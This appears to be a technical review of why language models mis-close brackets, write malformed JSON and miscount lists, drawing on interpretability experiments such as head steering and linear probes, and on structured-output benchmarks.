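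Rai and colleagues also tried steering on arithmetic with two numbers. Pythia-6.9b improved from 14.4% to 34.7% at multiplication, but GPT-2 XL, which may have lacked the ability to add or subtract, stayed at 0% on both. These results make it less likely that strengthening heads produces correct answers by some general effect.

Steering repaired GPT-2 Medium but failed on GPT-2 Small, and the difference remains unexplained. Each model has one head that is accurate at four closers, and their best heads have similar F1 scores. It is still possible that GPT-2 Small lacks a mechanism for closing the right number of brackets.

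*SMolLM* (2026) offers a possible parallel in very small models that write molecules as strings and run a block of layers in several passes. In the larger of two models, switching off one attention head in the first pass lowered the share of valid molecules by 23 percentage points, mainly through bracket errors. Switching off the whole first pass lowered it by only 0.5 points. The other heads in that pass may push toward wrong brackets when that head isn't there to counterbalance them, although the paper uses the comparison only to rule out general damage as the cause of the larger drop. In the smaller model, no single head dominated.

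### Dilution in longer lists

Interference can explain the one-line errors, but other bracket errors come from dilution. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced a case in which dilution produces the wrong closer. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, which leaves few enough connections for a person to follow. One task was to end a list with `]` if it was flat and with `]]` if it was nested.

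The model uses three steps.

1. The embedding of `[` activates a detector for open brackets.
2. A head in layer 2 averages this detector over all the tokens so far. The result serves as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold and promotes `]]` only if the average is high enough.

This is close to the averaging head in the theoretical design for Dyck-(k,D), but with a fixed threshold and no correction for length. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes `]]`. With the same two brackets among 20 tokens, the average is 0.1 and the model writes `]`. (The threshold here is only an illustration.)

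Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two failures and confirmed both. When they made a nested list long enough, the model closed only one bracket, and its errors increased as the depth signal weakened. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed two. The long-list failure also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability, which lack the forced zeros.

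The models were small and had only two answers to choose from, but the experiment connects a diluted signal to a wrong closer, which retrieval tests cannot do. It also gives a way to tell the two causes apart. Errors caused by dilution should disappear when the list gets shorter, while the errors in the `print(str(` prompts occur even though those prompts are already very short.

### One template and direct contributions

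Rai and colleagues' prompts differ only in the number they contain and in how often `str(` appears. No parenthesis is already closed, so counting the openers is enough. The total length also indicates the answer, because each extra opener adds a fixed amount of text. A head could therefore be right on all four tasks by responding to position instead of nesting. This is unlikely for L30H0, which still promoted the right number of closing parentheses on the earlier prompts, where several functions were used and some parentheses were already closed. The heads in the other six models have not been tested this way.

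Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic prompts may exaggerate the benefit of steering. They also chose the heads and multipliers using prompts from the same template as the test prompts. The reported gains are therefore better evidence of what the models contain than of how many bracket errors steering would prevent in real code.

The models date from 2019 to 2023, and no published study appears to have repeated the steering experiment on a current one. Newer models may no longer fail on this template. It is unknown whether the same kind of interference causes their errors on longer or more deeply nested code.

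Measuring only direct contributions leaves out most of the computation. It identifies the heads that raise a token's score at the end, but not the earlier components that compute the count those heads use. It also treats the contributions as separate terms, although some components may work by suppressing others.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple method of removing unused parts of a model can miss many of the parts behind a prediction. The researchers divided the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into thousands of small pieces and studied the prompt `< u , v`, after which the model gives `>` a probability of 55%. The simple method left 14 pieces that seemed to explain the prediction, but these no longer produced `>` when the researchers disturbed whichever other pieces would do the most damage. An explanation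 needed 158 pieces to pass this test.

The same experiment separates detecting that a bracket is open from identifying its type. Removing the two pieces with the largest direct contributions cut the probability of `>` from 55% to 5%, and much of the lost probability moved to other closing marks. Removing the attention output of the third of the four layers had a similar effect. The probability of `)` rose from 8% to 28% and that of `]` from 1.5% to 7.5%. The damaged model still predicted a closing mark, but it had lost the information that identifies `>` as the correct one. Rai and colleagues could not observe this kind of error because their prompts contain only one type of bracket.

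### Internal depth and the closer produced

A more direct check for read-out failure would compare the depth encoded inside the model with the closing brackets it writes. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) reports that linear probes recovered depth with high accuracy from small models trained on brackets, both on Dyck-1 and on strings that mix several independent types of bracket. The probes did little better than chance on control labels, so they were probably not just memorizing the data.

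*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) reports selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real depth and its accuracy on control labels. The gap was 49 percentage points with one type of bracket and 86 for one of the counts with six types. However, a probe's success at reading depth is weak evidence by itself, because a probe can read depth from any internal state that keeps totals of openers and closers, as Jiang points out.

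Even if nesting depth can be read from a model's activations, the model may not use it to choose a closing bracket. In the two-layer models of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, removing the directions that encode depth had almost no effect on closing distant brackets. Blocking attention from the closing position to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen connection lowered it by about one point.

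Each closing bracket in that test is a separate token, so the model needs the type of the most recent unclosed bracket rather than the number of open brackets. With merged tokens such as `))))`, the model needs that number to choose the right token. Depth may therefore matter more directly in the Python prompts than in these Dyck strings.

Removing the directions that a probe uses may also fail to remove the information. Jiang fitted new probes after such removals and found that they recovered the original accuracy, because the models stored the same quantity in other directions. When Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance, the task accuracy of two pretrained models fell by 71% and 89% in relative terms. Removing random sets of directions of the same size lowered it by less than 3%. The dissociation study also removed larger sets of directions, and its further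 tests suggest that depth helps determine where the model attends. Its finding that depth has little effect on the output therefore does not prove that the model ignores depth.

A larger model gives clearer evidence that internal stack information affects which closing bracket the model produces. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) traces bracket completion in a 16-layer model to 26 components. Some encode the tokens, some update a record of the open brackets, and others read the required type from that record and turn it into a closing bracket. Removing the 24 dimensions that hold the record from the components that write it cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of 24 dimensions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

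None of these experiments checks, for each wrong closer a pretrained model produces, whether the model represented the depth correctly at that moment. The L30H0 result comes close, because the head was nearly always right and the model was right less often. In list counting, where probe readings can be compared with a stated number, *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that Qwen and Gemma models shift toward the wrong digit in their middle to late layers.

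On long strings, a model may no longer hold the types of all the open brackets. Takashiro and colleagues took models trained on strings of at most 40 brackets and probed them on strings of 2,560 for the type of every open bracket. All five levels were still recoverable from their recurrent network. In the models they compared it with, mostly only the innermost type was recoverable, or the others were lost as their openers got farther away. Strengthening the output heads would not help if no part of the model can recover the type. In a transformer, though, a failed probe at the current position does not prove that the type is lost, because attention can still retrieve it from the original opener when the closer is due.

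## Malformed JSON, markup and code in collected outputs

Bracket puzzles and one-line code templates test one skill at a time, but in ordinary use models write open structure as part of a larger task, such as filling in a form from a document. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 collected such replies and classified the errors. Their prompts described the required format, and the researchers checked the syntax afterwards.

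### Short JSON from nine commercial models

For *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) collected 3,997 replies from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. To answer a question, each model listed the people, places and things involved, gathered facts about them, and then wrote an answer. Each of these three steps had its own schema, a description of the required fields and their limits. The prompt included the schema and told the model to return only JSON. A program checked each reply and, if it failed, sent the model the error message and let it try again, up to three times.

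The program rejected 1,126 replies.

| Main fault | Replies | Does the JSON parse? |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown fence around the JSON | 681 | Yes, without the fence |
| Text or list outside its length limits | 263 | Yes |
| Identifier in the wrong form | 126 | Yes |
| Copy of the schema instead of data | 38 | Yes |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | Unclear |
| Value that is not among the allowed options | 8 | Yes |
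| Parse error | 1 | No |

A Markdown fence is a pair of lines, each starting with three backticks, that marks a block of code for display. It makes a reply invalid as JSON even if everything inside it is correct. When Verma removed the fences, 48% of the 681 replies passed. The other 354 still failed: 327 broke a length limit, 26 had an identifier in the wrong form, and one left out a field.

None of the fenced replies had a syntax error inside the fence. The program can report a length or pattern violation only after the JSON has parsed, so the brackets also matched in the replies with those violations. The one parse error came from an empty reply that had used all of its 4,096 tokens, probably before the model wrote any visible text. Mismatched brackets could therefore have occurred in at most nine of the 3,997 replies, the ones that began with prose.

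Counting only the program's error messages gives a very different result, 691 parse errors, because the program reports a code fence or introductory prose as invalid JSON.

These replies are an easy test of bracket tracking, because a reply that follows the schemas has at most three brackets open at once and at most ten closing brackets. If models wrote an average of six closing brackets per reply (an illustrative figure) and got each one right 99.9% of the time, about 24 of the 3,997 replies would contain a bracket error. The actual number is nine or fewer, so models probably get more than 99.9% of closing brackets right on JSON this small.

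Size limits caused far more problems than brackets did. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to finish 24 of its 166 runs, and in each of those 24 it exceeded the length limit of the same field on every attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded limits by less. Its summaries that broke the 250-character limit were 9% too long on average. The schemas also required the model to state how many items it had put in a list of two to eight, and no reply that reached this check gave the wrong number.

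The faults differed between models, even models from the same company. Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures. It put a fence around all 475 of its first attempts, although the prompt forbade fences. After the error message, it kept the fence in 165 of its second attempts and in none of the later ones. Sonnet 4.6 never wrote a fence in 502 replies, while the newer Sonnet 5 did so in 41 of 313. GPT-4o returned a copy of the schema 29 times, and the GPT-5.6 models never did. These faults probably come from training, since these models can also write JSON without them.

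### Wrong values inside valid JSON

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested a wider range of models, 21 in all, on 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, each with a question and a schema for the answer. They used greedy decoding and limited each reply to 2,048 tokens. Nineteen models had parse failures in fewer than 2% of replies, including six that had none. The worst was GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, with 659 failures, or 13.2%. Some of these replies may have hit the token limit, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model lost track of brackets.

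Wrong values were much more common. In one record, the source gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote 25 to 35. The JSON was valid and the field had the right type, so only a comparison with the source could reveal the error.

About 15% to 24% of the values in valid JSON replies are wrong, depending on the model, according to an estimate that divides each model's value score in Singh and colleagues' benchmark by its share of valid replies. Singh and colleagues report 17% to 31% and describe these values as wrong despite valid structure. Their benchmark also counts every value in an invalid reply as wrong, which overstates the problem for models that often break the structure. For GPT-OSS 20B, the correction lowers the rate from 31% to 19%. Strict scoring inflates even the corrected rates, since the benchmark rejects, for example, "United States" where the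 expected answer is "American" and correct list items in a different order.

The benchmark also includes meeting transcripts and text extracted from PDF pages. The three kinds of input differ greatly in length, so comparing them is a rough test of whether long inputs lead to malformed JSON. The table shows the share of replies that parsed and followed the schema, with harder schemas given more weight.

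| | PDF pages | Wikipedia passages | Meeting transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input, in tokens | 527 | 919 | 7,373 |
| Share of hard schemas | 88% | 61% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 99.9% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 98.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 88.4% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 90.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 94.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.6% | 85.8% | 53.9% |

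Hard schemas and long answers, such as tables copied from a PDF, are a more likely explanation for most of the failures than competition from input tokens. Hard schemas contain lists of objects or at least three levels of nesting. If competition from input tokens were the main cause, models should do best on the PDF pages, which are the shortest inputs, but only Gemma-4-31B of the 21 models did better on them than on the Wikipedia passages. Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B did as well on meeting transcripts as on passages one-eighth as long. Small differences between models mean little because there are only 209 PDF records and 115 transcripts.

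*EHR-Bench* (2026), a test of language models for recruitment, examined 872 replies from each system. MiniMax-M3 wrote readable JSON only 34.2% of the time, compared with 98.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 100% for GPT-5.6-sol. A simple text search still found one clear verdict in every one of MiniMax-M3's replies, and 70% of those verdicts were correct. The model usually had the answer and lost the points because of its formatting. The share of readable replies alone can't show whether the formatting problem involved brackets, quotation marks or something else.

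### Truncation and loss of structure

Longer outputs fail in other ways. In *TEMPLAR*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to read batches of radiology reports and write a template for future ones. The template was a JSON object that listed the fields to complete for each part of the body and the values allowed in each field. A model wrote one template per batch and then merged its templates into one. The longest template for a single batch was 13,585 tokens.

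The researchers examined 409 raw outputs from medical models they ran themselves. After they removed any code fences and reasoning text, 115 outputs (28.1%) did not parse.

| Structure of the failed output | Outputs | Share of all 409 |
|---|---|---|
| Closers missing, classed as truncation | 78 | 19.1% |
| A second attempt begins before the first is complete | 17 | 4.2% |
| Complete object followed by surplus closers | 17 | 4.2% |
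| Matching brackets but another syntax error | 3 | 0.7% |

Most of the failures therefore look like cutoffs rather than lost brackets, but the figure of 78 is probably an upper limit on true cutoffs. Hu and colleagues sorted the failures by the brackets in the text rather than by a record of why generation ended. The same pattern would appear if a model ended its output too early by itself, or if it forgot one closing bracket in the middle and otherwise finished normally.

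Some of these outputs may have had both problems. They were missing between 1 and 59 curly brackets. A template arranged by body region, organ and field should need only a few levels, so a cutoff alone is unlikely to explain 59 unclosed objects. The model had probably stopped closing objects properly before it reached the limit.

The parser's error messages are a poor guide here as well. If a model stops in the middle of a quoted string and starts the object again, the parser reports an invalid control character. The brackets after that point belong to the new object, so comparing them with the old one gives little evidence of whether the model can track depth.

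#### Lists that never end

Repetition seems to explain many of the cutoffs. In one output from MedGemma-27B, a list of allowed values had 1,719 entries but only six distinct values, one of which was 130 characters long and appeared 1,714 times. Duplicates made up 5.0% of the content of such lists in outputs that parsed normally, compared with 80.7% in outputs that the researchers had to repair.

The model probably begins to repeat itself, and the text reaches the length limit before the model writes the final closing delimiters. Hu and colleagues point out that the association does not prove this happened in every case.

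A repeating list is an unusual failure to close. After each value, JSON allows either a comma or a closing bracket, and the model keeps producing the comma. Every token is valid, so a syntax check finds no error until the text stops. The model may still be tracking that the list is open, even though it fails to end it.

ClinFusion-32B repeated itself one level higher, in the fields themselves. One output contained 509 fields, only 32 of them distinct. Each field's list of values had just two entries and ended properly, but the model failed to end the structure that contained the fields.

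#### Cutoffs on request and by surprise

Hu and colleagues screened seven Doubao Seed models through an online service that reported why generation ended. They set no limit on output length, but the service reported that four of the models had stopped because of a length limit, after 11,541 to 21,623 tokens.

A fifth model, seed-1.6, finished its template in the screening. When the researchers sent it the same prompt twice at temperature zero, the first output ended normally after 10,099 tokens and was valid JSON. The second hit a length limit after 10,098 tokens, leaving five curly brackets open, and failed to parse. A single run can therefore be misleading about a model's reliability.

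Other models wrote far longer JSON without breaking it. Successful merged templates were about 24,000 to 44,000 tokens long, and every output the researchers evaluated from hosted general models parsed. Suppose such a template has 30,000 tokens and one closer for every 50 tokens, or 600 closers in total. At 99.9% accuracy per closer, only 55% of these templates would parse. The hosted models must be more accurate than that on this task, unless their providers silently enforced JSON syntax.

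### Deeper schemas

The studies so far reveal little about depth, because most of their schemas are shallow. *DeepJSONEval* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) focuses on it. Models read a text and fill in a schema with three to seven levels of nesting and an average of 17.5 fields, on subjects ranging from patient records to video games. The paper tests 12 models on 164 schemas with three or four levels and 361 with five to seven.

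The table shows five of the models. "Valid" means the output parsed and matched the schema, and "exact" means every value was also correct.

| Model | Valid, 3–4 levels | Valid, 5–7 levels | Exact, 3–4 levels | Exact, 5–7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 98.6% | 69.5% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 96.4% | 70.7% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 30B A3B | 100% | 90.9% | 66.5% | 46.5% |
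| Qwen3 14B | 97.0% | 89.5% | 62.2% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.0% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 42.7% |

All 12 models scored lower on the deeper schemas. For Claude Sonnet 4, the drop in validity is too small to be meaningful. It got all 164 shallower schemas right and failed on 5 of the 361 deeper ones, but a model with that same failure rate at both depths would get all 164 right about one time in ten. The drop is much clearer for Qwen3 32B, which failed on 5 of the shallower schemas and 59 of the deeper ones. The smaller Qwen3 14B did better, so size does not explain Qwen3 32B's low score.

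The validity score measures more than bracket errors, because it also falls when a field has the wrong type. In one example with a deep schema, the model wrote `"4 GB"` where the schema required the number 4. It also wrote two whole sections of the object twice and listed only two of three sensors. These errors show that the model lost its place in the content, but they can occur even when every bracket is matched.

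The same example shows how deep schemas produce runs of closing brackets. Each sensor has the form `{"SensorType": {"SensorSubtype": {"CalibrationData": 1.05}}}`, so a model that writes compact JSON must end every sensor with three curly brackets. If the tokenizer merges them into one token, the model must output the right number in one step, as in the Python prompts that Rai and colleagues used. Line breaks and indentation between the brackets would split this into several smaller steps.

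#### Depth or the number of fields

The deeper schemas also came with longer prompts and may have had more fields. More fields would lower the exact-match score even if depth had no effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, a constant error rate per field would explain the whole drop from 69.5% to 52.6% if the deeper schemas had 1.8 times as many fields.

Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence against length as the explanation. For most models, reply length accounted for less than 5% of the variation in scores. However, they analyzed overall scores and didn't compare short and long replies at the same depth. A weak correlation across the whole benchmark could hide a stronger effect on syntax in a few long replies.

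A better-controlled experiment would give models the same fields and values at two nesting depths, three levels and seven. A second comparison would keep the nesting at three levels and increase the number of items from 10 to 500. Without such comparisons, the benchmark supports the claim that deeper schemas are harder for models from 2025, but not the claim that depth alone causes the difficulty.

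### Unclosed tags in markup and code

Markup is nested like JSON, but an end tag such as `</table>` names the element it closes, whereas JSON has only two closing brackets. A model that loses track of which element is open can therefore write an end tag of the wrong type.

The markup language determines whether a missing end tag is an error. An XML parser rejects any document with an unclosed element. In HTML, some end tags are optional, so `<ul><li>one<li>two</ul>` is valid even though neither list item has one, and browsers silently repair many real mistakes. Counting unclosed tags would therefore overstate the errors in HTML, and checking whether the page displays would miss many of them. Neither measure is comparable with a JSON parse rate.

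Hu and colleagues observed one clear case of an unclosed tag. Some models write their reasoning between a pair of tags before they answer. In 2 of 22 outputs, Hulu-Med-30A3 opened this reasoning block, began to repeat itself and never closed the block. Both outputs ended without any of the requested JSON. A JSON parser can detect only that the object is missing, although the failure began earlier, in the reasoning block.

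Lisp expressions often end with a long run of closing parentheses, which resembles the four-parenthesis case where the GPT-2 models failed.

### Surplus closers after further training

An extra closing bracket is a particularly informative error because cutting the output short can't produce it. In the 17 radiology templates with this error, the object was complete before the extra brackets began. The model had closed every bracket correctly, but it kept writing closing brackets when it should have ended the text.

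Hu and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so random sampling of an unlikely token is a poor explanation for these errors. After a complete object, where the depth is zero, the models must have ranked another closer above the end-of-text token. They may have lost track of the depth, as probably happened in Altabaa and colleagues' small Dyck-1 models, or they may have tracked it correctly but had a weak tendency to stop.

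Further training can make surplus closers much more common. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* reports them in 20 of 53,888 samples (0.04%) before this training and in about 28,000 to 30,000 samples (52% to 56%) afterwards.

Further training changes a model's weights but normally not its number of layers or attention heads. If the original model could avoid surplus closers almost every time, a limit of its architecture can't explain why they became so common. The likely cause is the change in weights, which may have damaged the model's ability to track depth or given it a habit of adding closers at the end.

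These two possibilities predict different errors. If depth tracking is damaged, the model should omit closers as well as add surplus ones, and errors should become more frequent as nesting gets deeper. If the model has learned an ending, it should add the same closer or group of closers to shallow and deep code alike. If probes of the model's internal depth still indicated zero just before the surplus closer, the error would be a read-out failure introduced by training.

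A scoring program can hide this kind of damage. When an output failed to parse, Hu and colleagues discarded any extra closing brackets after a complete object. This repair recovers usable templates without adding content, but a benchmark that applies it and reports only the final score would not distinguish a model that always adds an extra bracket from one that never does.

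## Miscounted lists

To close a JSON array after the right number of items, a model has to count them, much as it has to track open brackets. Researchers have tested counting with three tasks.

| Task | Example | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a given list | "How many items are in this list?" | The number of items in the prompt |
| Writing a list of a requested size | "Write 50 test cases." | The number written so far, compared with 50 |
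| Stating the size of its own list | An object with an array and a `total` field | The number of items it has just written |

A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. Most of the evidence about what causes the errors comes from asking models to count the items in a given list, because every model can get the same prompt and the answer is a single number.

### Different models, different wrong answers

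In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, published in September 2026, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt shows a list in square brackets, such as `[beach door window letter bird]`, and asks for the number of items as a single integer. Each list has 3 to 15 items separated by spaces. For each length, the researchers made 20 lists of each of five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings of letters and digits. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain the errors.

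The table shows the percentage of correct answers on lists of common words, by number of items. Each cell covers 20 lists.

| Model | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 75 | 50 | 75 | 20 | 95 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 85 | 65 | 100 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 85 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95 | 85 | 80 | 95 | 60 | 85 | 60 | 65 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 85 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
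| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 15 | 75 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen-32B correctly counted all 20 lists of ten items, only one of the 20 lists of eleven, and 15 of the 20 lists of twelve. Neither a limit on how far the model can count nor attention dilution would produce this pattern, because either would make longer lists harder. The model usually answered 12 for lists of eleven and 14 for lists of fifteen.

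Other models failed differently. When Llama-70B was wrong on common words, its answer was too low 99% of the time. OLMo's wrong answers clustered on a few numbers, mainly 8, 9 and 11. These error patterns are distinctive enough that a classifier given 40 wrong answers from one of the seven models identified the model 93% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

These results may mean that each model tends to give certain numbers as answers. A model that often answers 12 will do well on lists of twelve even if its count is imprecise, so a high score at one length is weak evidence that it counts well. The smaller Gemma-9B, for example, gives nearly the same answer for all longer lists, so it is right at some odd lengths by accident.

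Qwen-32B did better on common-word lists of 10, 12 and 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 and 15, and instruction tuning widened the gap from 47 to 77 percentage points. The cause of such gaps is still unclear. Ait Hou and colleagues checked how often each integer appears in 50,000 of OLMo's training documents, but these frequencies did not predict the model's accuracy on lists of eight or more items.

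The errors also occur in a setting closer to practical use. When the prompt asked how many arguments the model would pass to a software tool, Qwen-32B and Gemma-27B still did better at even lengths. A model that has to fill in an argument count could therefore make the same mistakes.

### Tokens, phrases and filler

Tokenization is a common explanation for counting errors. If a tokenizer splits each item into several pieces, the model has to work out which pieces belong together before it can count the items. Lists of random strings should then be the hardest to count. One list of eleven random strings takes 49 tokens, while a list of eleven common words takes 11.

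All seven models did better on the random strings than on common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points. With eleven items, Qwen-32B scored 55% on random strings and 5% on common words. Random strings are also more distinctive, which may make them easier to keep apart, so the result rules out only the simplest version of the explanation, that more tokens make a list harder to count.

Another test used lists in which one item was a two-word phrase such as "new york", so a list of ten items had eleven words. When the number of items was even, Qwen-32B gave the number of items in about 65% to 78% of its answers and the number of words in at most 12.5%. Odd numbers of items are less informative. With eleven items, 85% of the answers were 12, which Ait Hou and colleagues attribute to the model's tendency to answer with even numbers. But that list also has 12 words, so the answer could also come from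 counting words.

Putting about 760 tokens of filler text before the list also lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy, from 100% to 90% on lists of five and from 5% to 0% on lists of thirteen. Prompt length therefore does not explain why lists of thirteen are hard. The experiment does not directly test dilution among the items themselves, because the filler contained nothing the model had to count.

### The count in the residual stream

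Ait Hou and colleagues fitted linear probes to the residual stream at the position where the answer begins, to find out whether the models had the right count internally. They used 520 lists of common words, 40 for each length. At the last layer, the probes gave the true count for 92% to 98% of the lists, while the models' own accuracy ranged from 30% to 89%.

The overall figure doesn't show whether the probe succeeds only when the model does, so the researchers looked separately at lists the model had miscounted.

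| Method | Accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|
| Probe for the true count | 85% to 96% |
| Always giving the most common true count among the errors | 11% to 26% |
| Probe for the number that the model wrote | 40% to 76% |

With shuffled labels, a probe was only about 7% accurate over all the lists, roughly what guessing among 13 lengths would give, so the probes were not just memorizing the data.

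The comparison with the model's own answer is harder to interpret. The last layer determines what the model writes next, so the model's choice must be present there in some form, but a probe that estimates a quantity may be a poor way to read a choice between tokens.

Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, so every answer from 10 to 15 begins with the token `1`. The digit that distinguishes 11 from 12 comes at the next token, probably one position after the state that the probe reads, so the researchers also needed evidence from that later position. When they supplied the `1` for a list of eleven items, Qwen-32B gave `2` a probability of 88.5% and `1` a probability of 11.1%, although the correct digit, `1`, had been ahead in the middle layers.

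This looks like a read-out failure. Changing the sampling settings would not fix it, because even plain sampling would produce the correct digit only about one time in nine.

#### Why the probe fails on longer lists

The probes work only within the range of lengths used to fit them. When Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe to lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, it never gave the correct count at any layer. Its average estimate was about 9.9 for every longer list.

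In another test, the researchers left out a single length, such as 12, and fitted the probe to all the others. For each length from 11 to 14, the probe was right more than 70% of the time when that length was left out. The failure is therefore not fully explained by the probe never having seen the number.

The results are consistent with the model storing the count along something like a curve. Points on a short stretch of a curve are nearly in line, so a probe can estimate a left-out length from its neighbors, which it could not do if each count had an unrelated code. Beyond 10, the curve may turn in a direction that the probe does not measure, which would explain why the estimate stops rising. If the count were stored along a straight line, with each further item moving the state the same distance, a probe fitted to short lists should also work on longer ones.

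A curve is only one possibility. The researchers conclude that the model's count has limited resolution and isn't a direction that continues indefinitely, so their results don't show that a model holds an accurate count of a 500-item list.

### A repair that does not transfer

Ait Hou and colleagues traced much of the push toward the wrong number in Qwen to a late feedforward layer. Changing that layer's output might correct the answer, so they multiplied it by −0.5, which reverses its direction and halves its size.

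To avoid overstating the benefit, the researchers repeatedly split the errors at odd lengths in half, chose the best layer on one half, and measured the repair on the other. The repair corrected about 20% of the errors in Qwen-32B and 25% in Qwen-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma-27B. An earlier trial on Gemma had suggested about 69%, but that figure was misleading because the trial used only eight errors and chose the layer on those same errors.

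Even in Qwen, the repair corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182 that had been right. Another method added the average difference between the internal states for the correct and the wrong number. It corrected 28% to 43% of the errors in the three models, but Gemma's accuracy fell from 100% to 35% on a sample of lists it had previously got right.

The researchers conclude that models can make the same error but need different repairs. However, the errors of Qwen and Gemma are less alike than one would expect from their shared label. These are their average scores over all five kinds of list.

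| Model | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88% | 23% | 83% | 43% | 68% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62% | 10% | 13% | 8% | 14% | 8% |

Qwen-32B does better at all three even lengths, but Gemma's advantage comes almost entirely from lists of ten. Gemma may just be biased toward the answer 10, which would help explain why a repair for Qwen's errors does not help.

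Mistral-Small-24B also does better at even lengths, but its wrong answers are more spread out, and the researchers predicted that the repair would have almost no effect. The repair corrected 28% of the errors.

A much simpler change, telling the model to list the items before giving the number, did work. With this prompt, Qwen-32B and Gemma-27B reached about 98% to 100% accuracy at both odd and even lengths, and OLMo reached 97% to 100%. The model can update its count as it lists each item, so it no longer has to produce the answer in one step. R1-Distill did not get the same benefit from its usual reasoning, although the researchers did not test it with the instruction to list the items.

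### Two accounts of the failed read-out

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, looks for the fault in the final step, where the model compares its internal vector with a fixed vector for each token. Suppose the internal vector is nc + r, where n is the count, c is the direction that represents it and r is everything else. The score of a digit with vector w is then

w · (nc + r) = n(w · c) + w · r.

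If c is at right angles to w, the term containing n is zero, so the count has no direct effect on that digit's score.

In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the count direction was about as closely aligned with the vectors for numbers as random directions were. The average cosine was 0.016 for the count direction and 0.013 for random directions, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles.

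Garcia then retrained only the output vectors for the digits 1 to 9 and tested the model on four tasks, one of which was to give the length of a list. The scores below come from a test in which the model could choose only among the nine digits.

| Task | Original model | Probe | Retrained digit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| List length | 57.7% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Counting one kind of thing in a passage | 13.7% | 98.7% | 60.7% |

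The repair shows that the final state contains enough information to determine the length of short lists, but not that the angle explains the original errors. The unmodified model was right on more than half of the lists, so some of the information must already reach the digits, perhaps through later layers that transform it first.

The model's score also depends on whether its answers are restricted to nine digits. When it could choose any token, it scored 0% on list length before the repair and 92.7% after similar training. Garcia reports that the main alternatives to the digits were spaces, newlines and punctuation. Writing a space before the answer is not a counting error. On the passage task, the model with retrained digit vectors scored 0% when it generated text freely. Adjusting the attention weights instead raised the score to 83.1% on average, in runs that trained on several counting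 tasks together.

#### A late layer that writes a fixed number

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes a different fault. When asked how often the word "apple" appears in a prompt that repeats it ten times, Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. Linear probes can read the correct count from both models, and Venkatesh argues that a late feedforward layer overwrites it with a fixed number.

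Removing that layer tests this claim directly, and the results differ between the models. In the 1B model, removing it never produced a correct answer. The model still answered 8 for lists of ten apples, and its answer for lists of 12 and 15 changed from 8 to 16. The layer therefore influences the answer, but something else must also be wrong.

The 3B model gives better support. Venkatesh replaced the layer's output with its average over prompts that listed ten different words.

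| Apples in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after the replacement | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The answers now follow the count closely, whereas the unmodified model answers 14 for a range of list lengths starting at ten. The layer seems to block a count that the rest of the model could use.

"Overwriting" is still too strong a word for the 1B model. Just before the layer acts, the number the model is closest to outputting is 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples. A probe can read the right count at that point, but the count is not in a form that the output uses. That part of the result fits Garcia's account better.

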